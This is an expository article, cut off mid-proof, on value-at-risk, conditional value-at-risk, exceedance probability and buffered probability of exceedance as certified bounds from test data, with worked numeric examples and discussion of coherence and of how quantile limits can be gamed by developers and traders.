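# Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and exceedance probability as certified quantities

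## What are the four quantities, and how are they related?

Exceedance probability, value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and buffered probability of exceedance are four numbers that describe the bad end of a range of outcomes. Each is defined in terms of a loss L, a number that measures how badly one use of a system went, where higher is worse. The loss can be the money a bank loses in a day, the amount by which the load on a bridge exceeds its strength, or the harm score that a reviewer gives to one answer from a chatbot. Because the loss varies from one use to the next, nobody can promise its next value, but an engineer or a regulator can limit some feature of its distribution.

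The four quantities describe only the worst outcomes. The mean covers all outcomes, so it can be low despite a few disasters if most uses are harmless. Exceedance probability and value-at-risk describe where the bad tail of the loss distribution begins. Conditional value-at-risk and buffered probability describe the average loss inside that tail.

### What a certificate is

Nobody observes the whole distribution of L. A tester sees a finite number of cases and has to reason from them to all the uses still to come. A certificate is an upper bound that the tester computes from the test data and that is correct with a stated confidence. Write R for the quantity of interest and U for the bound, which is some function of the n test losses L₁, …, Lₙ. Then U is a certificate with confidence 1−δ if

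P(R ≤ U) ≥ 1−δ

for every loss distribution that the tester's assumptions allow. The randomness here is in U, since R is a fixed number that happens to be unknown. With δ = 0.05, a team that repeated its whole test campaign many times, with fresh cases each time, would get a correct bound in at least 95% of the campaigns in the long run. It cannot tell whether the one bound it actually holds is among the correct ones.

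The inequality holds only under certain conditions. The system tested must be the same version that people use, and no developer may have tuned it on the test cases. The system may behave randomly, in which case its randomness is part of each draw. The cases must be independent, so a thousand near-copies of one case do not count as a thousand cases. They must also be drawn from the same distribution as the cases that arise in use. The tester must choose the scoring rule, the quantity and δ before looking at the results, unless the bound covers all the choices at once. If any of these conditions fails, the tester can still calculate U, but the stated confidence no longer has any basis. For example, if users bring harder cases than the tester drew, U bounds a feature of the tester's distribution and may be far too low for theirs.

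Readers often confuse two probabilities, p and δ. The tail share p is a fraction of uses, so p = 0.01 refers to the worst 1% of outcomes. δ is the probability that the test data lead to a false bound. A complete statement needs both, for instance "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of uses have a loss above 20", where p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. More testing allows a smaller δ or a tighter bound, but it doesn't change how dangerous the system is. Finance adds to the confusion because most writing in the field, including *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008), uses "confidence level" for 1−p. The 95% in a bank's 95% value-at-risk therefore specifies a quantile of the loss, not confidence in the data.

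One example will serve throughout. A system has a loss of 0 in 90% of uses, 10 in 8%, 20 in 1.5% and 100 in 0.5%. The mean loss is 1.6. Suppose a tester who does not know these figures runs 200 independent cases. The chance that none of them has a loss of 100 is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Estimation and Asymptotics for Buffered Probability of Exceedance* (Mafusalov, Shapiro and Uryasev, 2015) gives the general form. If a loss exceeds some level with probability q, then N cases all stay at or below that level with probability (1−q)ᴺ. When the worst loss is missing from the data, a tester who reported the sample's tail figures would understate the danger. A certified bound has to be far enough above the sample figure to hold in nearly all test campaigns, including most of those in which the worst loss never appears.

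### Exceedance probability and value-at-risk

Let τ be a threshold, the loss level above which an outcome counts as a failure. The exceedance probability is

POE(τ) = P(L > τ).

The inequality is strict, so a loss exactly at the threshold does not count as a failure. In the example, POE at τ = 20 is 0.005, but it would be 0.02 if a loss of 20 counted as a failure, so the convention should be stated in writing. *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2010) also leaves the borderline state out of the failure set for bridges, ship hulls and vehicle frames. Exceedance probabilities are common in engineering safety. Mafusalov and colleagues mention the probability that a nuclear plant's radiation release exceeds a specified level, and note that government regulations use the concept.

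Value-at-risk turns the question round. The user fixes a share p of worst outcomes and asks for a loss:

VaR₁₋ₚ = min{z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1−p}.

VaR at level 1 − p is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most p. In the example with p = 0.05, P(L ≤ 0) = 0.90 is below the required 0.95 and P(L ≤ 10) = 0.98 is above it, so VaR at level 0.95 is 10.

The definition needs the minimum because the equation P(L ≤ z) = 1−p can have no solution, or many, when the distribution has atoms, which are single loss values with positive probability. In the example, the distribution function jumps from 0.90 to 0.98 at a loss of 10 and never takes the value 0.95. Every level above 0.90 and up to 0.98 therefore has the same VaR. At level 0.98, every z from 10 to just under 20 solves the equation, and the minimum picks 10. At a level slightly above 0.98, VaR jumps to 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev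 (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this instability "distressing" in a measure on which people stake enormous sums. POE also jumps as the threshold changes, from 0.02 at τ = 19.9 to 0.005 at τ = 20. Atoms arise in ordinary settings, such as a rating scale with a handful of grades or any finite set of n test results, where each observed value has a weight of at least 1/n.

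A limit on VaR and a limit on POE are one and the same requirement:

VaR₁₋ₚ ≤ τ ⇔ P(L ≤ τ) ≥ 1−p ⇔ POE(τ) ≤ p.

The left-hand step holds because VaR is the smallest z that satisfies P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1−p, and P(L ≤ z) never falls as z rises, so τ satisfies the condition exactly when τ ≥ VaR. The right-hand step follows from subtracting both sides from one. Engineers call a limit on this kind of probability a chance constraint. Sarykalin and colleagues note that some professional communities prefer VaR and others prefer the probability.

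VaR got its name and its prominence in bank risk management. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the levels in common use. In 2002 they described VaR as part of industry regulations. According to Sarykalin and colleagues, Basel I and Basel II, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, use the VaR of a portfolio's daily loss minus its mean. This variant measures how wide the loss distribution is.

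### Conditional value-at-risk

VaR at level 0.95 is the loss at which the worst 5% of outcomes begins. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over that 5%. For a continuous loss L, CVaR₁₋ₚ is the mean of L given that L is at least VaR₁₋ₚ.

Atoms spoil the short definition. In the example, outcomes of 10 or more make up 10% of uses and average 16. Outcomes above 10 make up 2% of uses and average 40. Neither group is the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in their 2002 paper, solved the problem by splitting the atom. Take all of the 2% above 10, then add three of the eight percentage points that lie at 10:

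CVaR₀.₉₅ = (0.005 × 100 + 0.015 × 20 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 1.1 / 0.05 = 22.

CVaR is also a weighted average of VaR and the mean loss beyond VaR. The weight on VaR is the share of the tail that the split atom fills, here 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, which again gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22. The figures 16 and 40 are called "lower" and "upper" CVaR, and some older texts define CVaR as one or the other. Both can differ a lot from CVaR proper, and unlike it, they are not coherent risk measures. Coherence means, among other things, that the risk of a sum of losses is never more than the sum of their risks.

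The splitting can look odd when the distribution is a list of test results, because a tester may have to average a fractional number of them. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses, f₁ to f₆ in rising order. At level 2/3, the tail is one third of the probability, which is two whole scenarios, and CVaR is the plain average of f₅ and f₆. At level 7/12, the tail is 5/12 of the probability, or two and a half scenarios. Only half of the fourth scenario is in the tail, so f₄ gets half the weight of f₅ and f₆, and CVaR is (1/5)f₄ + (2/5)f₅ + (2/5)f₆.

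A formula that takes care of atoms by itself is the average of the upper quantiles:

CVaR₁₋ₚ = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ VaR₁₋ᵤ du.

As u runs from 0 to 0.05 in the example, VaR₁₋ᵤ is 100 over an interval of length 0.005, then 20 over 0.015, then 10 over the remaining 0.03. These lengths are the weights in the calculation above. CVaR is never below VaR at the same level, since every quantile in the average is at least VaR₁₋ₚ. CVaR also changes continuously with p. In the example it is 100 for every p up to 0.005, then 40 at p = 0.02, 22 at p = 0.05, 16 at p = 0.10, and 1.6, the mean, at p = 1.

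The other formula is the one that made CVaR practical. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR₁₋ₚ = min over t of { t + E[(L−t)₊] / p }.

To see why, raise t by a small amount ε. The first term grows by ε, and the second shrinks by about ε × P(L > t)/p. Raising t therefore lowers the total while P(L > t) is greater than p, and gains nothing once it is p or less. The minimum is at t = VaR₁₋ₚ, where the expression equals VaR₁₋ₚ plus 1/p times the expected excess over it, which is the tail average. In the example at p = 0.05, t = 0 gives 32, t = 10 gives 10 + 0.6/0.05 = 22, and t = 20 gives 28.

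Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted the formula for choosing investments. An investor can minimise over t and the portfolio together, without computing VaR first, and with a finite list of scenarios the problem often reduces to linear programming. The formula is useful for certificates because CVaR is the minimum over t, so the expression at any single t is an upper bound on CVaR. A tester who picks t in advance can therefore bound CVaR by bounding one ordinary mean, E[(L−t)₊]. Bounding that mean from data is the harder step, and it requires the mean to be finite.

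Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the term "conditional value-at-risk" and the minimum formula in a manuscript of September 1999, published in 2000. It covered only continuous losses, and the 2002 paper gave the general definition. The 1999 manuscript lists "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as existing names, and mentions similar measures in earlier work on optimisation under uncertainty. "Expected shortfall" is now a common synonym. Rockafellar and Royset proposed "superquantile" because "value at risk" is a financial term that doesn't suit engineering subjects such as bridges.

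### Buffered probability of exceedance

CVaR takes a share of outcomes and returns a loss. A structural engineer usually has the loss level already, from a limit on crack width or deflection, and wants a probability. The buffered probability of exceedance, bPOE, meets that need by running CVaR backwards. It is the share of worst outcomes whose average loss equals the threshold:

bPOE(τ) = the p for which CVaR₁₋ₚ = τ,

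for any τ between the mean loss and the largest possible loss. For τ at or below the mean, bPOE is 1. For τ at or above the largest possible loss, it is 0.

At τ = 20 in the example, bPOE is 0.06. The worst 6% of uses consist of the 0.5% with a loss of 100, the 1.5% with a loss of 20, and half of the 8% with a loss of 10. Their average loss is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4)/0.06 = 20. The loss of 100 is 80 above the threshold and has probability 0.005, so it contributes an excess of 0.4. Losses of 10 are 10 below the threshold, so a probability of 0.04 is needed to offset that excess. These milder outcomes are the "buffer" in bPOE's name. The further the failures lie beyond the threshold, the more buffer is needed to bring the average down to it, so bPOE reflects how bad the failures are.

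Rockafellar and Royset illustrate this with a normally distributed loss of mean −1 and standard deviation 1, where a loss above 0 is a failure. The failure probability is 0.16. The buffered failure probability is 0.38, because the worst 38% of outcomes average to zero. Those outcomes start at −0.70, so the ones between −0.70 and 0 form the buffer.

Like CVaR, bPOE is also a minimum, and the formula follows from the one for CVaR. The inequality CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ τ holds when some t satisfies t + E[(L−t)₊]/p ≤ τ. For τ below the largest possible loss such a t must lie below τ, and the inequality rearranges to E[(L−t)₊]/(τ−t) ≤ p. The smallest p that works is therefore the minimum of the left-hand side over t < τ. Now put a = 1/(τ−t), and the ratio becomes

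bPOE(τ) = min over a ≥ 0 of E[(a(L−τ) + 1)₊].

Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) state both versions in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions With Application to Portfolio* and note that they also hold for losses with atoms. In the example, the minimum for τ = 20 is at a = 0.1. The terms for losses of 0 and 10 are zero there, a loss of 20 contributes 0.015 × 1, and a loss of 100 contributes 0.005 × 9, for a total of 0.06.

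The expression inside the mean is a ramp. It is zero for losses below τ − 1/a, reaches 1 at the threshold and keeps rising beyond it. POE is the mean of a step that is 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. For every a, the ramp is at least as high as the step, so bPOE is never below POE. The ramp also removes the jumps seen in POE. Between τ = 19.9 and τ = 20, bPOE falls from 0.0606 to 0.06, while POE falls from 0.02 to 0.005. In the example, bPOE(τ) = 0.6/(τ−10) for thresholds between 16 and 40, so 1/bPOE is linear in τ there. Mafusalov and Uryasev (2018), in *Buffered probability of exceedance*, prove that 1/bPOE is piecewise linear for any discrete loss.

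One point needs a convention. Suppose the largest possible loss has positive probability, as 100 does in the example. At τ = 100 the minimum formula gives that probability, 0.005, while the definition above gives 0. Mafusalov and colleagues choose 0 and restrict the minimum formula to lower thresholds. Norton and colleagues mention "upper" and "lower" versions of bPOE, which agree for continuous losses. The version with 0 at the top is the lower one, and it is the one that makes the link to CVaR exact:

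CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ τ ⇔ bPOE(τ) ≤ p, for 0 < p < 1.

For a threshold τ between the mean and the largest possible loss, CVaR₁₋ₚ falls as p grows and equals τ only at p = bPOE(τ), so CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ τ exactly when p ≥ bPOE(τ). For thresholds at or above the largest possible loss, both inequalities always hold. For thresholds at or below the mean, both are false, provided the loss varies. The convention matters when τ = 100 and p = 0.001. CVaR is then 100, which meets the limit, but a buffered probability of 0.005 would exceed p and break the equivalence.

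Rockafellar and Royset defined buffered failure probability in 2010 for continuous losses and a threshold of zero, and said their paper was the first to introduce it directly. Mafusalov and colleagues credit an earlier work by Rockafellar with suggesting the idea. Mafusalov and Uryasev, and Norton and Uryasev in parallel work, extended it to any threshold and any distribution under the name bPOE.

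### Two guarantees, each in two units

Given the two equivalences, the four quantities reduce to two guarantees. Each guarantee can be stated as a loss at a fixed share or as a share at a fixed loss.

| Guarantee | In loss units, at p = 0.05 | As a probability, at τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| On where the worst outcomes begin | VaR = 10 | POE = 0.005 |
| On the average of the worst outcomes | CVaR = 22 | bPOE = 0.06 |

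Suppose the requirement uses p = 0.05 and τ = 20. The example system passes in the VaR form because 10 is below 20, so it also passes in the POE form, where 0.005 is below 0.05. It fails in the CVaR form because 22 is above 20, so it also fails in the bPOE form, where 0.06 is above 0.05. Switching between VaR and POE, or between CVaR and bPOE, changes only the units of the requirement, but switching between rows of the table can change whether the system passes.

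A certificate for POE also certifies a bound on VaR. If a tester has shown with 95% confidence that POE at τ = 20 is at most 0.03, then with the same confidence VaR at level 0.97 is at most 20, because the two statements are true of exactly the same distributions. The conversion needs no extra data or allowance for error. However, a certificate at one threshold may give only a loose bound on VaR at other levels. In this example, it also implies that VaR at level 0.95 is at most 20, but the true value could be 10.

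An upper bound on bPOE is also an upper bound on POE, and an upper bound on CVaR is also one on VaR, but not the reverse. Rockafellar and Royset describe the gap between the two probabilities as usually modest, and in their normal example bPOE is about 2.4 times POE. The closed formulas of Norton and colleagues give the factor for other distributions. For an exponentially distributed loss, it is e ≈ 2.72 at every threshold above the mean. For a Pareto loss, whose tail falls off as a power of the loss with exponent a, it is (a/(a−1))ᵃ. This is about 3.4 for a = 3, exactly 4 for a = 2 and about 14 for a = 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and bPOE is 1 at every threshold, however small POE is. In the running example, which has one rare large loss, the factor is 12. The gap is therefore modest only for light tails, and a tester who knows POE cannot put a useful limit on bPOE without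 also knowing something about how large the losses beyond the threshold can be.

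## What does each bound rule out, and what does it leave open?

A certificate on CVaR or bPOE also bounds VaR and POE, since the average of a tail is never below the loss at which the tail begins. In symbols, for the same p and τ:

CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ τ ⇔ bPOE(τ) ≤ p ⇒ VaR₁₋ₚ ≤ τ ⇔ POE(τ) ≤ p.

The middle arrow preserves the confidence 1−δ, but the converse implication does not hold. The running example has a loss of 0 in 90% of uses, 10 in 8% and 20 in 1.5%. Changing only the size of the loss in the remaining 0.5% shows how badly the converse fails.

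| Worst loss | VaR at 0.95 | POE at 20 | CVaR at 0.95 | bPOE at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 112 | 0.305 |
| 3,780 | 10 | 0.005 | 390 | 1 |

VaR and POE, the first two columns of results, are the same for all three systems, so a tester who knew both exactly could not tell the systems apart. CVaR rises by one for every ten units added to the worst loss, because that loss makes up a tenth of the probability in the 5% tail. When the worst loss is 3,780, the mean loss reaches 20, so bPOE is 1.

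*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) gives a financial example. One investment strategy loses $1 million with probability 1% and $2 million with probability 0.5%. Another loses $1 million and $10 million with the same probabilities. Both have a VaR of $1 million at the 99% level, but if neither has any other losses, their CVaRs at that level are $1.5 million and $5.5 million. *Buffered environmental contours* (Dahl and Huseby, 2019) uses a river as its motivating example. Whether the river floods matters less than how far the water rises above the standard level, which mostly determines the damage.

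### How far a tail-average bound reaches

A bound on CVaR also limits the probability of losses far above the bound. Assume that losses are never negative and that CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ c. Pick any level s above c and write q for P(L > s). By the implication above, losses greater than c have probability at most p, so all the losses greater than s lie inside the worst share p. The losses in that share, each weighted by its probability, add up to p × CVaR, which is at most pc. Those above s contribute at least qs to the total, and the others contribute nothing negative. So qs ≤ pc, or

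P(L > s) ≤ pc/s for every s > c.

With p = 0.01, c = 10 and s = 1,000, the CVaR bound limits losses above 1,000 to one use in 10,000. A VaR bound with the same p and c limits them to one use in 100, and the limit is the same for losses above a million. When p = 1, CVaR is the mean and the formula is Markov's inequality, the standard way to bound a tail probability using a mean.

The same argument limits the average loss over any smaller share of worst outcomes. The worst share u, with u below p, cannot contribute more to the expected loss than the whole tail does, so its average loss is at most pc/u. With p = 0.01 and c = 10, the average loss is at most 100 over the worst 0.1% of uses and at most 1,000 over the worst 0.01%.

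The bound depends on losses being non-negative. If some uses bring a gain, gains inside the tail can offset large losses. When the gain is never more than m, shifting all losses up by m gives the bound p(c+m)/(s+m). With m = 90 in the example, the limit on the probability of a loss above 1,000 rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0009. This correction is necessary for a bank's profit and loss, but not for a harm score that starts at zero.

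The bound pc/s also shows that a CVaR limit allows very large losses if they are rare enough. A system that has a loss of 1,000,000 with probability 10⁻⁷ and no loss otherwise has a CVaR of exactly 10 at p = 0.01. It meets the limit, but at 100 million uses a day it would produce about ten such losses daily. The certificate caps size multiplied by frequency. If a loss of a million is unrecoverable, a low average is not enough, and the tester needs a limit on the largest possible loss. No finite set of test results can establish that limit without further assumptions.

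### The price of the stronger guarantee

A buyer who only wants the failure probability to be below p can ask for a certificate that bPOE is below p. This is a stronger guarantee, but the developer has to build a safer system to meet it. The ratio of bPOE to POE measures how much safer the system has to be.

The ratio of bPOE to POE is e for an exponential loss because the average excess over any level is the mean μ. The tail whose average is τ therefore begins at τ−μ, so bPOE at τ equals POE at τ−μ. Lowering the level by μ multiplies POE by e. For a Pareto loss with tail index a, Norton and colleagues use the fact that the outcomes above a level γ also follow a Pareto distribution, which starts at γ and has mean aγ/(a−1). Setting this mean equal to τ gives γ = τ(a−1)/a, so the ratio is (a/(a−1))ᵃ. The tail begins at τ/2 when a = 2 and at τ/11 when a = 1.1. As a grows, the ratio falls towards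 e.

For a normal loss, the ratio of the buffered failure probability to the failure probability is below e and rises towards it as the threshold moves further into the upper tail. In Dahl and Huseby's example, the loss has mean −2.5 and standard deviation 1.5, and the structure fails when the loss exceeds 0. The failure probability is 0.048 and the buffered failure probability is 0.121, a ratio of about 2.5.

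A system with an exponential loss meets a bPOE limit of 0.01 only if its true failure probability is at most 0.0037. With a Pareto loss, that probability must be at most 0.0025 at a = 2 and at most about 0.0007 at a = 1.1.

These figures describe particular families. In general, the ratio of bPOE to POE can be anything from just above 1 to 1/POE, the point at which bPOE reaches 1. The three systems in the table have ratios of 12, 61 and 200. By contrast, a system with a loss of 21 in 0.5% of uses and 0 otherwise has a bPOE of 0.00525 at τ = 20, only 5% above its POE. The stronger guarantee is only slightly harder to meet when failures stop just past the threshold, and much harder when a few of them lie far beyond it, which is roughly what a buyer who cares about severity would want.

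### Failures and near-failures

For a continuous loss, bPOE is a sum of two probabilities:

bPOE(τ) = P(L > τ) + P(v < L ≤ τ),

where v is the loss at which the averaged tail begins. The first term counts failures. The second counts outcomes between v and the threshold, the buffer of Mafusalov and colleagues, which one can read as a probability of near-failure. In Dahl and Huseby's example the tail begins at −0.743, half a standard deviation below the threshold, and the 0.121 consists of 0.048 for failures and 0.073 for near-failures.

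The second term can be read as a count of close calls there, but not always, because the buffer grows with the severity of the failures even when there are no more close calls. In the running example at τ = 20, the buffer is 0.055, all of it from uses with a loss of 10 or 20. When the worst loss becomes 1,000, the buffer grows to 0.30, although the system has no more close calls than before. Of that 0.30, 0.205 comes from uses with a loss of 0, in which nothing went wrong. The buffer includes them because more uses are needed to offset the worse failures.

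For the same reason, bPOE alone does not give the failure rate. A system with a loss of 21 in 5.7% of uses and 0 otherwise has a bPOE of 0.06 at τ = 20, the same as the running example, but fails about eleven times as often. A reader who sees only a bound of 0.06 cannot tell frequent mild failures from rare severe ones, but stating POE beside it makes the difference clear.

### Averages over many uses

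The two probabilities do stay close in one setting. Let Yₙ be the average of n independent losses with the same distribution, such as claims on an insurer's policies, and let c be a threshold above the mean of Yₙ. Under suitable conditions, P(Yₙ > c) falls exponentially in n, roughly as e⁻ⁿᴵ, where the rate I depends on c and on the distribution of a single loss. In *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities*, Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues (2019) prove that bPOE at c falls at the same rate I. They describe this as the first rigorous result to connect the two in this way.

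Half of the proof is the inequality that bPOE is at least POE. The other half uses the fact that the mean of any ramp (λ(Yₙ−c) + 1)₊ is an upper bound on bPOE. If the ramp is steep, it starts to rise just below c. We split its mean into two parts at some higher level c+m. Below c+m, the ramp is at most λm+1, so this part is at most λm+1 times the probability that Yₙ reaches a level just below c. That probability falls at a rate close to I. Above c+m, the ramp keeps rising, but the probability of such averages falls at a faster rate, and this part is negligible for large n. The constant λm+1 does not affect the exponential rate, and a steeper ramp brings the rate as close to I as we like.

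The theorem concerns only the exponent, so bPOE can still be several times POE at any given n, and for normal losses the ratio settles near e. The theorem also assumes that E[exp(λL)] is finite for every λ, where L is a single loss, which holds for normal losses but not for exponential or Pareto losses. It does not cover a single use, which is what most safety tests sample. In the running example, the lone loss of 1,000 stays as far from the threshold as before.

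### When a developer tunes the system to pass

So far the system has been treated as fixed, but in practice a developer who knows the requirement will change the system until it passes. A limit on VaR or POE gives the developer no reason to make failures past the threshold milder, or to avoid making them worse. The developer can cut costs in ways that make the remaining failures worse, and the system will still meet the limit as long as those failures don't become more frequent.

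The best-known analysis of this effect comes from finance. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models a risk-averse investor who trades stocks and a riskless bond continuously up to a fixed date to maximise the expected utility of final wealth. The probability that final wealth falls below a given floor must be at most α. This is a POE limit with the loss of wealth as L and p = α. The market is complete, meaning the investor can buy any pattern of final wealth across the possible states of the world, at a known price for each state.

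A contract that pays out in a crash costs more, per unit of probability, than one that pays out in a mild downturn. The value-at-risk limit restricts only the probability that wealth ends below the floor, so the cheapest way to comply is to insure against mild downturns and leave the worst states, whose total probability is exactly α, uninsured. In good states, the investor's final wealth then varies much as it would without the limit. In intermediate states, it sits exactly at the floor. In the worst states, it drops abruptly to a level below what an unconstrained investor would have, because insuring the intermediate states used up money. For a standard family of utility functions and constant market conditions, Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected loss in those worst states is at least as large as it would be with no limit.

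Basak and Shapiro compare this with a limit on the expected shortfall of wealth below the floor, weighted by state prices. This weighted shortfall is closely related to CVaR but not identical to it. Without the weights, the limit would be E[(L−τ)₊] ≤ ε, which implies that CVaR₁₋ₚ is at most τ + ε/p by the minimum formula for CVaR. Basak and Shapiro report that leaving out the weights changes their results only slightly. Under the weighted limit, the investor partly insures even the worst states and loses less in them than an unconstrained investor.

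In the worst states, losses under the VaR limit range from 1.01 to about 16 times those under the expected-loss limit. The largest ratio is for the least risk-averse investor, with a one-year horizon, α at 5% and a cap on expected losses much tighter than the VaR limit, so the comparison is not like for like. For an investor with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon, Basak and Shapiro give the present value of the losses that the VaR limit allows. With the expected-loss cap closest to that value, the ratio is about 2.0 at α = 1%, 1.6 at 2.5% and 1.3 at 5%. Compared with having no limit, losses under the VaR limit are only 1% to 10% larger across all the settings. The model is good evidence that a quantile limit fails to restrain the worst losses, but weak evidence that it makes them much worse.

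### Objections to the model

The main objection is that the model applies the limit only once, to wealth at the final date, and nobody checks the investor in between. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, argue that banks recompute VaR as trading desks change their positions. When their model reapplies the limit throughout, the investor always takes less risk than an unconstrained one, and extreme losses become less likely. They also find that any limit on the tail average is then equivalent to some limit on VaR. Basak and Shapiro had said that their solution keeps its structure when the constraint applies repeatedly, but they offered the details only on request.

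The equivalence in Cuoco and colleagues probably depends largely on the short intervals over which the desk computes its risk. Over a short interval, gains and losses in models of this kind are close to normal. For normal losses with a given mean, VaR and CVaR both rise and fall with the standard deviation, so limiting one limits the other. If so, frequent checks would not help with a loss like the one in the running example, where the worst outcome can grow tenfold without changing VaR.

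Prices in the Basak and Shapiro model also move without jumps. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add jumps and find that the investor comes closer to insuring all states, which eases the problem.

Another objection applies to CVaR as well as VaR. Basak and Shapiro assume that the investor dislikes large losses at least in proportion to their size, but a trader who can lose only a job and a reputation has different preferences. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) studies such traders, who are cautious about gains but seek risk once they are losing. In typical complete markets, neither a VaR limit nor a CVaR limit lowers the expected utility such a trader can reach. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) extends the analysis to other risk measures.

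This is the same gap that the bound pc/s left open. Suppose the trader promises to pay an amount X in a set of very bad states with total probability q. If buyers pay k per unit of probability for money in those states, the promise raises kqX today and adds at most qX/p to CVaR. In the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices, k grows without limit as the states get worse. The trader can therefore raise any sum while keeping qX as small as needed, by promising very large payments in states that almost never occur. The trader invests the proceeds, and somebody else bears the loss of X if one of those states occurs.

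Few engineers have this much control over where their system's failures fall, and the result depends on a market that pays without limit for taking on remote disasters. If a developer has some of that control and does not bear the worst losses, though, a CVaR limit restrains them less than the comparison with VaR suggests. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that VaR and CVaR limits do restrain the trader if they apply throughout the trading period. Armstrong and Brigo instead propose a limit on expected utility, computed with a second, risk-averse utility function, and show that in reasonable markets even a mildly risk-averse one restrains the trader. Such a function gives each further unit of loss more weight than the one before it, whereas CVaR gives every unit beyond the quantile the same weight, 1/p.

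## Do bounds on the parts give a bound on the whole?

So far each bound has described a single loss distribution, but testers often have several. A bank measures the loss of each trading desk, a plant operator tests pumps and valves on different rigs, and a service may have separate test cases for each group of its users. Whether the separate certificates give a bound on the whole depends on which quantity they bound and how the parts combine. The bank's daily loss is the sum of its desks' losses. Each use of a service comes from only one group, so the service's loss distribution is a mixture of the groups' distributions. Bounds on CVaR can be added to bound the CVaR of a sum, but they do not carry over to a mixture. Bounds on VaR and POE do carry over to a mixture, though simply adding them does not give a valid bound for a sum.

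### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for a risk measure R and called a measure that has all four coherent. Kouri (2019), in *Higher-Moment Buffered Probability*, writes them for losses X and Y:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every use, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- Translation equivariance: R(X + c) = R(X) + c for any constant c.
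- Positive homogeneity: R(kX) = kR(X) for any constant k ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).

Monotonicity lets a tester score cautiously. If a reviewer cannot decide whether a loss is 10 or 20 and records 20, the recorded loss is never below the true one, so a certificate for the recorded loss also holds for the true loss. Translation equivariance means that a known extra cost of 5 in every use raises the bound by exactly 5, with no new tests. Positive homogeneity lets a bound in dollars be converted to euros. It also means that two copies of one loss, which always rise and fall together, have exactly twice the risk of one copy.

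If the risk measure R is subadditive, the bounds on the parts of a system add up to a bound on the whole, however the parts depend on each other. This matters because testing two parts separately doesn't show how often both go wrong in the same use.

Adding certificates lowers the guaranteed confidence, whichever quantity they bound. If each of k bounds is false with probability at most δ, the probability that at least one is false is at most kδ. For twenty certificates at 95% confidence, kδ is 1, so the total has no guarantee. To state the total with 95% confidence this way, the tester needs 99.75% confidence in each part.

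### VaR at a fixed level does not add up

VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose two independent components each lose 1 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, and p = 0.05. Each component has no loss in 96% of uses, so its VaR at level 0.95 is 0. Both avoid a loss in only 0.96² = 92.16% of uses, which is less than 95%, so the VaR of the sum is 1. A developer could therefore split a product into two modules, certify a VaR of 0 for each, and ship a product whose VaR is 1.

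CVaR satisfies the axiom here. Each component has a CVaR of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. For the sum, a loss of 2 has probability 0.0016, and losses of 1 make up the remaining 0.0484 of the 0.05 tail, so CVaR is (0.0032 + 0.0484)/0.05 = 1.032. This is below the total of the two components' CVaRs, 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

With a hundred independent components of this kind, every VaR is still 0 and the VaR of the total is 7. If the components always fail together, which is the dependence an engineer would fear most, the total is 100 in 4% of uses and its VaR is 0, the lowest possible value. If the failures bunch so that 79 components fail at once in slightly more than 5% of uses, the VaR rises to 79.

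The violations don't require independence. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes two risky bonds that never default together, each with default probability q. For any tail probability p between q and 2q, each bond has a VaR of 0, but a portfolio of both has a VaR equal to the full value of one bond. The paper uses the same example to show that "lower" CVaR, the average of all losses at or above VaR, is not subadditive. In the two-component example, lower CVaR is 0.04 for each component and 1.02 for the sum.

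Violations also occur when the distributions have no atoms. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two independent assets whose returns are standard normal plus an occasional shock of −10, which hits each asset with probability 0.009. At p = 0.01, the VaR of each asset is 3.1, slightly above the 2.3 it would be without shocks. The VaR of the pair is 9.8, more than the sum of 6.2, because the probability of at least one shock is about 0.018, which exceeds p.

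In all three examples, p lies between the failure rate of one part and the failure rate of the whole. If a developer tunes each part until it just meets a VaR limit, each part's failure rate ends up slightly below p, where VaR limits on the parts are most likely to fail to bound the VaR of the whole.

### Why tail averages add up

The published version, Acerbi and Tasche (2002), is a standard reference for the coherence of CVaR, under the name expected shortfall. Their definition is coherent for every loss distribution, with or without atoms. Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, say that nobody can name a definite first prover, because an older theory of integrals already contained a general theorem that covers CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche's own proof splits the atom at VaR. A shorter one, which Embrechts and Wang recommend for undergraduates,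 starts from the minimum formula for CVaR. Let t₁ and t₂ be the VaRs of X and Y, where the two minima lie. Then

CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y) = t₁ + t₂ + E[(X−t₁)₊ + (Y−t₂)₊]/p.

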